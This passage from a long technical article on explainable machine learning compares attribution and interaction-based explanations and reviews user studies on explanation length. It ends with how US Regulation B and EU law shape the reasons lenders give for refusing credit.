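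The other way is to use a stricter test, which assumes the worst value of a free feature separately for each term. Suppose x2 appears in two terms, which contribute −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is always 1, so the decision is safe. The stricter test adds the two worst cases to get −4, so it fixes x2 unnecessarily. The explanation is still correct, but it may be longer than it needs to be.

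Refaeli and colleagues compared both methods with greedy removal on nine datasets, using models with pairwise interactions. With small blocks, the explanations were shorter on all nine. For HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, they contained an average of 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for two greedy searches. The stricter test gave the shortest explanations on only four datasets.

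These guarantees cover only small changes to the input, within a radius of 0.1, so a large change to a feature outside the explanation might still reverse the decision. In a test on bike rentals, allowing interactions among up to four features instead of two improved accuracy only slightly, from 0.916 to 0.930, and the method could no longer explain every prediction.

### What each approach leaves out

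| Approach | Explanation of the small model | What it leaves out | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | x1 adds 1; x2 and x3 together add 2 | How the members of a group combine | One prediction |
| Regions | x1 + 2·x2 if x3 = +1; x1 − 2·x2 if x3 = −1 | The effect of crossing between regions | The whole model |
| Clusters of rankings | Three equal shares for every case | Signs and interactions | Finding groups of cases in a dataset |
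| Sufficient set | x2 = x3 = +1 makes f positive | The size of the output | One decision, or a classifier as a whole |
| Limited model | x1 + 2·x2·x3 | Interactions above the permitted order | Either, if the analyst can choose the model |

The groups that iSHAP finds for one input may not hold for another, so collecting them over many predictions does not produce a global explanation. A regional explanation can explain a single case only if the question is about changes that keep the case in its region. Changing only features outside a sufficient set cannot reverse a decision, so someone who wants a different outcome can use the set to rule out those changes.

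## Testing what readers learn from shorter and longer explanations

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead readers about what the model does. Comparing the explanation with the model cannot reveal this, so researchers have to test people as they use the explanation. The right test questions depend on what readers need the explanation for.

### What readers need to find out

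| Reader's task | What the reader needs to know | Omission that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Debug a model | Whether it relies on something it should not | A feature or combination that matters in only a few cases |
| Judge one case | Whether to accept this prediction | An unusual combination of values |
| Compare two models | Which will predict better on new data | Differences that appear only when the inputs change |
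| Act on a refusal | Which changes would reverse it | Changes that work alone but not together, or the reverse |

An explanation length that suits one task may fail for another. A developer can spot a fault from a short list, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", but a refused applicant may need more. Suppose the model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 approves applicants only when f is positive. An applicant at (−1, +1, −1) is refused because f is −3. The SHAP values are −1, −1 and −1, which suggests that all three features are equally worth changing. But changing x1 alone raises f only to −1, which is still a refusal. Changing either x2 or x3 alone raises f to 1 and reverses the decision, while changing both leaves f at −3.

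Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training to develop *EUCA*, a guide to designing explanations for such users. Participants considered pricing a house, checking their diabetes risk, buying a self-driving car and identifying birds for an exam. The interviews covered 11 goals, including detecting bias, checking a surprising prediction and improving a predicted outcome. For each goal, participants chose and ranked cards that showed 12 forms of explanation, including a plot of a feature interaction. After five interviews, the researchers dropped some cards, such as rules laid out in a table, because people found them hard to interpret. This is an easy way to learn what readers want before building anything, but it cannot show what they would learn, because the cards contained placeholder content and nobody had to predict a model's output.

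### Early experiments on length and completeness

The music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues is an early test of whether people understand a system better when an explanation covers more of it. The recommender found listeners with similar tastes, took artists from them, and chose songs with 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a computer science background heard up to eight recommended songs and received one of four sets of paper explanations:

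- high soundness and high completeness
- medium soundness and medium completeness
- high soundness and low completeness
- low soundness and high completeness

The researchers lowered soundness by replacing the 100 trees with one simpler tree or with a rule that used a single feature. They lowered completeness by showing fewer of the similar listeners and leaving out the overview of the process. They scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones.

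People with the fullest explanations had three of the four best scores. The researchers had expected the medium version to work best, but most of its readers scored near the bottom. Explanations with high soundness but low completeness also led to poor understanding, and readers of the two high-soundness versions expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. Readers of the single-feature rule reported more mental demand and gave the three lowest trust ratings. One could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. Yet readers of that version were also the most positive that the explanations were worth the effort.

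All 17 participants at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though every version listed all of the recommender's inputs. A short explanation could therefore help readers by stating plainly what the model does not use. Even the fullest version displayed only four of the 100 trees for each song, so the study does not show that people can absorb a complete list of interactions.

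A much larger series of experiments found that more detail can also hinder people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices using a linear model. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all their details, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for nearly all of them.

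People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported 0.25 points more confidence in it, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. But they did not follow their model's predictions more closely, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

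When a model seriously overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not. In a later experiment, this difference almost vanished when a note drew attention to the unusual layout, which suggests that information overload was the cause. Such a note may help someone judging a single case more than another list of weights would.

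These experiments measured the drawbacks of longer explanations but did not measure what readers lose when an explanation leaves something out. The short explanation was complete because the model it described was linear, with only two features and no interactions.

How much a longer explanation slows readers also depends on what is added. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested people on sets of if–then rules. Almost every increase in complexity slowed them down, but extra lines and newly defined concepts did so much more than repeated variables. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) varied the same properties in three tasks and two subject areas, and measured performance in three ways. Interactions between features often introduce new concepts, such as "warm for winter", so they may be especially slow to read.

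For the task of comparing models, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, added a placebo. They showed 796 people explanations of two models of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. Each person made ten such choices, with between 1 and 19 features on display. Some saw SHAP values or the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso), while others saw random numbers in the same kind of bar chart. The data came in a dense version and a sparse version that added eight features. The percentages of correct choices were:

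| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP values | 52.6 | 69.5 |

On the sparse data, SHAP looks almost 20 percentage points better than guessing, but only nine points better than the placebo. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with useless explanations picked the model with the lower displayed error, which was correct in six of the ten sparse examples. Ridge weights did worse than random numbers on the sparse data.

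The researchers found no evidence that the number of displayed features affected the chance of a correct choice. They estimated its effect on the log-odds of a correct choice at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of each extra feature, then at the upper end of the interval, going from 1 to 19 features would raise a 50% success rate to about 75%. The result is therefore weak evidence that length makes no difference.

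### Showing readers interactions or several explanations

Later studies looked at more than single lists of attributions. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that explains an interaction between features by adding one feature at a time. For bike rentals, it first plots the average prediction for each hour of the day, then for weekends only, then for winter weekends. Five machine learning experts tried the tool and gave it a usability score of 82 out of 100, which counts as excellent.

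All five participants quickly understood how the tool narrows the data by one feature, and with some help they could read plots with several. But they all struggled with the view that separates a new feature's main effect from its interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. The tool's high overall score therefore did not show that its display of interactions was clear. The plots also mix the effects of correlated features, as marginal plots do, so they can mislead even someone who reads them correctly.

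In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 people with a technical background either LIME or SHAP explanations of a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. They asked these readers what the model would predict from one feature alone, and then from two together. Average scores for LIME and SHAP did not differ significantly, either for understanding the features' effects or for predicting the model's output.

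The participants then saw more explanations, including some for cases the model had misclassified, and answered the same questions about the same test cases again. The number who correctly identified both the true class and the model's wrong prediction rose from 4 to 15 of the 24 LIME readers, and from 7 to 12 of the 22 SHAP readers. Some of this gain may come from practice.

People's comments about the explanations poorly predicted how well they did. Eight SHAP readers complained that the plots had confused them, for example by showing too many bars, yet their scores had improved with the extra explanations. Of 20 people asked to compare two earlier tasks, 15 found the first harder, but none of those 15 answered the second task's questions correctly. LIME readers who took longer scored higher, while the more experienced often answered faster and did worse.

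Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, tested several explanations side by side. Thirty people with data science training, most of them students, judged whether a model had correctly predicted kidney injury in 12 patients. For each patient, they answered three times as the researchers added explanations:

| Explanations on screen | Correct answers |
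|---|---|
| One Break Down explanation | 52.2% |
| The same, plus a curve showing how the prediction changes with one feature | 63.6% |
| Both, plus Shapley values and sometimes another curve | 65.8% |

Most of the gain came from the first addition. The second lowered accuracy for three of the 12 patients, in one case from 53% to 33%. The share of answers that people felt definite about rose from 23.1% to 35.3% between the first answer and the last. Of the 21 people who described drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of reading so many explanations.

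The study had no control group, so people may have improved partly because they had more time to think. They also answered "I don't know" 7.5 percentage points less often at the end. If they replaced those answers with guesses that were right half the time, accuracy would have risen by almost four points without any better understanding. The researchers had picked patients for whom three experts agreed on what the explanations showed, so ordinary cases may be less clear.

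### Preference, confidence, speed and correct answers

People may prefer a longer explanation when the extra part answers an obvious question. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) compared statements such as "even if you asked for $65,000, you would be successful" with versions that added a reason, such as a fair credit score. Fifteen people judged which version would be more useful to a loan customer, and they chose the longer one 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% of the time for refused ones. The study measured only preference and did not ask participants to predict any decisions.

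People who prefer simpler explanations do not necessarily read them faster. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people which of two equally good ways of packing items into bins was easier to understand. People preferred orderly, simple arrangements, but only one of three measures of simplicity reliably predicted faster decisions. This is only indirect evidence about explanations of a model, because the study tested packing plans rather than attributions.

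An explanation can also improve people's decisions even when they find it harder to understand, so choosing explanations by clarity ratings could rule out the more useful one. In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people decided on eight loan applications with different kinds of AI assistance. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy more than other kinds of assistance did. Participants found counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the prediction, less understandable, but these explanations improved their accuracy overall. When the AI was right, counterfactual explanations also made people more likely to follow it and reduced their mental effort.

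*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on attributions. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets. Each review came with one of eight versions of Shapley values or with no explanation, in random order and with the same layout. No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. Observational attributions increased confidence the most, raising the odds of a higher rating by 58%.

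The version that concentrated credit on the fewest features was among those participants most often found confusing. Another version, which treats absent features as zero, had the lowest ratings for clarity and lengthened the typical review by about 16%. Across individual cases, participants tended to be less confident when the attributions were more concentrated, and none of the usual technical scores predicted greater clarity or confidence. Greater confidence would not have been an advantage, since the decisions were no more accurate.

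### Running a reader test

A practitioner can test a short and a long explanation on the people who will use them:

1. Choose about ten cases and work out the correct answers by running the model. If readers will have to catch the model's mistakes, include cases where it is wrong.
2. Assign people at random to the short explanation, the long explanation or no explanation. Give all three groups the same inputs, predictions and instructions.
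3. Ask what the model would predict if one feature changed, and then if two changed together. Allow "I cannot tell" as an answer.
4. For every question, record the answer, the time taken and the person's confidence. Ask which explanation people like only after they have finished.
5. Compare the groups on each measure separately.

The two-feature questions matter because some incomplete explanations pass every test of single changes. For the small model at (+1, +1, +1), where the output is 3, a careful reader could reach these predictions:

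| What the reader has | x1 changes | x2 changes | x2 and x3 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values 1, 1, 1, read as slopes | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Narrow LIME slopes 1, 2, 2 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| "x1 adds 1; x2 and x3 together add 2" | 1 | cannot tell | cannot tell |
| The full formula | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Readers using the LIME slopes would correctly answer every question about changes to a single feature. Researchers should count "I cannot tell" answers separately, because readers who know that an explanation is incomplete are less likely to act on a wrong answer than those who guess confidently.

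The control group, which sees no explanation, shows how much people can work out from the cases and from common sense. Jalali and colleagues renamed the features F1 to F5 after participants in a trial run relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate. Renaming isolates the effect of the explanation but removes knowledge that readers would have in practice. Keeping the real names and comparing with the control group is better when the aim is to choose an explanation for actual use. Adding a group that sees a placebo, such as random attributions, would show whether people respond to the information or just to the presence of a chart.

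Random assignment also avoids a problem in the interviews by Okeson and colleagues, where everyone saw the single ranking before the four rankings. If there are too few people for separate groups, each person can see both versions on different cases, with half the people starting with the short version. People may still apply what they learned from the first version to the second.

If readers answer more questions correctly with the long explanation but take twice as long, the choice between versions depends on how much time they have and how serious a mistake would be. If the long explanation makes readers more confident but no more accurate, the short one is safer.

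### What small samples cannot show

A test needs more people than most of these studies had if it is to detect a moderate difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is about

n = 7.85 · [ p1·(1 − p1) + p2·(1 − p2) ] / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the shares of correct answers and each person answers one question. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% takes 167 people per group. Asking more questions helps, but ten answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of ten people, because some people do better throughout. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, ten questions each would reduce the requirement to about 47 people per group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues set their sample size in a similar way, using a pilot study and choosing in advance the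 smallest difference they wanted to detect.

Small studies are useful for finding problems. When all five experts struggled with one view in *FINCH*, its designers had good reason to change it. But if none of five people has a problem, up to 45% of similar readers could still have it, at 95% confidence. In the music recommender study, each version had only four or five readers, so one unusually able person could have changed how the four versions ranked. Aryal and Keane collected 480 choices, but from only 15 people, too few to show much about how preferences vary in a wider population.

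Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study shows that confidence can rise without a detectable gain in accuracy. Although the study was fairly large, it could have missed a real benefit. For the version of Shapley values that people found clearest, the estimate and standard error are compatible with anything from a 19% fall to a 74% rise in the odds of a correct decision.

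## Reducing an explanation to a few reasons for a credit decision

US law requires a lender that refuses a credit application to give reasons that are few and accurate. EU law also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated credit decisions, but it requires different information. A notice can meet the US standard and still not tell the applicant what to change, especially if the lender's model contains interactions between features.

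### The US duty to state the principal reasons

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

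The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for the rule, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Its other requirements concern accuracy:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant may not see, such as the age of a car.
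- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.
- If a single factor, such as bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

A lender that used a credit score must also disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so they do not replace the reasons for refusal.

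The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two relevant circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025: *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on the duty to give reasons when a lender uses complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of sample forms. The agency called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation, and the commentary has no exception for complex models, so a lender that uses a neural network still has to give accurate reasons.

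### The comparison group behind the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. The average is for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Lenders may also use any method that gives results substantially similar to either.

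Suppose the pass mark is 90 and a refused applicant has 65 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average of those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | −20 | 25 | −5 |
| Payment history | 35 | 45 | −10 | 52 | −17 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | −5 | 14 | −4 |
| Total | 65 | 100 | −35 | 91 | −26 |

Income is the main reason this applicant scored less than a typical one, and payment history is the main thing that separated this applicant from people who barely passed. Both reasons are accurate, but neither shows what would have been enough to pass. Raising income to the average of all applicants would bring the total to 85, and raising payment history to the average of those who just passed would bring it to 82.

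For a score that simply adds up points, these gaps are exactly the interventional SHAP values, with the comparison group as background data:

φ_j = points for factor j − average points for factor j in the comparison group

A lender that replaces its scorecard with a complex model and SHAP therefore still has to choose a comparison group. It also has a new problem, because the commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own points, and a factor in a model with interactions may not. SHAP gives each factor a separate score by dividing the joint effect among the interacting factors.

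### A refused applicant with two reasons

Suppose a lender uses the model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 and refuses anyone who scores below 0. The feature x1 is +1 for applicants with savings and −1 for those without. The feature x2 is +1 if the applicant chose a repayment date early in the month and −1 if late, and x3 is +1 if the applicant's payday is early in the month and −1 if late. The model favours applicants whose repayment date and payday fall in the same part of the month.

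An applicant with savings, an early repayment date and a late payday has the inputs (1, 1, −1) and a score of −1. With all eight possible inputs as background data, the SHAP values are 1, −1 and −1. A notice based on these values would give two reasons, "repayment date" and "payday". The model scored both factors, and together they guarantee refusal with or without savings, so the notice appears to meet the commentary's standard.

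But the applicant might reasonably treat the two reasons as a list of things to fix, and fixing both would lead to the same refusal:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Refused |
| Repayment date only | 3 | Approved |
| Payday only | 3 | Approved |
| Both dates | −1 | Refused |

Adding a direction to each reason would not help, because "Repayment date too early" would be true for this applicant but false for one who is paid early in the month.

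Comparing the applicant with people who just passed does not solve the problem either. People without savings whose dates are both early or both late have the lowest passing score, 1. Compared with someone whose dates are both early, this applicant differs unfavourably only in payday, so payday gets an attribution of −4. Compared with someone whose dates are both late, the applicant differs unfavourably only in the repayment date, which also gets −4. If the two groups are equally common, SHAP averages these comparisons and gives −2 to each date. The notice would again list both dates, although each comparison contains only one reason. An analyst who looked for interactions only in the full decomposition for this background would find none for the pair, because the separate effects of −2 and −2 add up to the joint effect of −4.

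A better notice would combine the two factors into one reason and describe the changes that matter:

> Your repayment date and your payday fall in different parts of the month. We would have approved this application if either date had been different, so that both fell in the same part. Changing both would not have affected the decision.

This notice gives one reason instead of two and lets the applicant choose the easier change, which is probably the repayment date. Regulation B does not require the extra detail, but the commentary does not forbid it. One of the standard reasons on the regulation's sample notice already combines factors: income is insufficient for the amount of credit requested. Proper use of the sample forms still satisfies the duty to give reasons, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked in August 2026.

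To find cases like this, a lender can rerun the model after changing each factor alone and then each pair. With 20 factors and one alternative value for each, this takes 20 + 190 = 210 runs per refused applicant, and more if factors have several alternative values. This search would miss a refusal that could be reversed only by changing three or more factors together.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving the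 customer this information, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that giving the customer only an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

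This goes further than the US commentary, which does not require a lender to explain how a factor counted. The formula x1 + 2·x2·x3 would be a complete explanation of the small model, but most applicants would need help to understand it. The bare reasons "repayment date" and "payday" would be concise but would not explain how the lender used the data. The combined notice comes closer to meeting both requirements. A notice that described only single changes could still mislead, because a later repayment date or an earlier payday alone would have led to approval, but both changes together would have led to refusal.

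The ruling concerns the current GDPR. The European Commission has proposed amendments, but they were not yet law when the law firm White & Case reported on them in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and its start date

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. It applies when a decision based on a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness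 count as high-risk.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The GDPR will usually be the relevant law for a fully automated refusal. Article 86 could matter more when a loan officer makes the decision but relies on a model's score.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, but it did not amend Article 86 or postpone it.

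The practical effect of Article 86 before December 2027 is uncertain. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the legislators postponed other provisions by name but not this one. A lender whose model was already in use has a further argument. Under the amended transitional rules, the Act covers high-risk systems introduced before the new classification date only if their design later changes significantly. The exceptions are the prohibited practices and special provisions for public authorities and certain large EU databases. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about an automated refusal.

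### The case for short lists and its limits

A short list is easier to read, and the experiments on apartment prices in the previous section support keeping explanations short when a model is simple. A standard format could help applicants compare notices from different lenders, and help regulators compare how a lender treats different applicants. But these comparisons work only if lenders choose reasons the same way. In the scorecard example, two lenders with identical scores could give the same person different main reasons because they used different comparison groups.

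Short lists also reveal little about a lender's model. In the EU, though, a company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The combined notice would also reveal little about the model, because it shows the applicant what the decision would have been for three other inputs, but not the scores, the coefficients or the pass mark.

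*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argues for fuller explanations because people need enough information to recognise a violation of their rights and decide whether to complain. BEUC wants companies to disclose the system's purpose, the data used and how that data led to the outcome, without waiting for a request. This information could expose an incorrect record or possible discrimination, which a list of reasons might not. But a longer explanation does not necessarily solve the problem of the two dates, because an account of every input could still fail to mention that two of them matter only in combination.

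Short lists also mislead when any one of several factors is enough for refusal. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a recent missed payment or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. If the two problems are independent and each affects half of all applicants, the average chance of approval is ¼, and SHAP gives each problem −⅛. The notice would again list two equal reasons, but this applicant must resolve both problems, whereas the applicant with mismatched dates must change only one. The number and size of the reasons do not distinguish the two cases, so the lender has to state in the notice whether one change is enough.

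Limiting an explanation to four reasons can leave out a group of similar factors altogether. Suppose five overlapping measures of debt each lower an applicant's score by 2 points, and four unrelated factors each lower it by 3. The four largest reasons would not include debt, although debt lowered the score by 10 points in total. Reporting the debt measures as one reason would put debt first, but the lender would still have to describe it specifically enough for the applicant to understand which debts counted.

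When features are dependent, observational SHAP can also list a factor that the model never used, because it gives some attribution to proxies such as x4. Listing one as a reason would break the commentary's rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. Interventional SHAP gives such proxies zero attribution, so it is the better choice for a notice under Regulation B.
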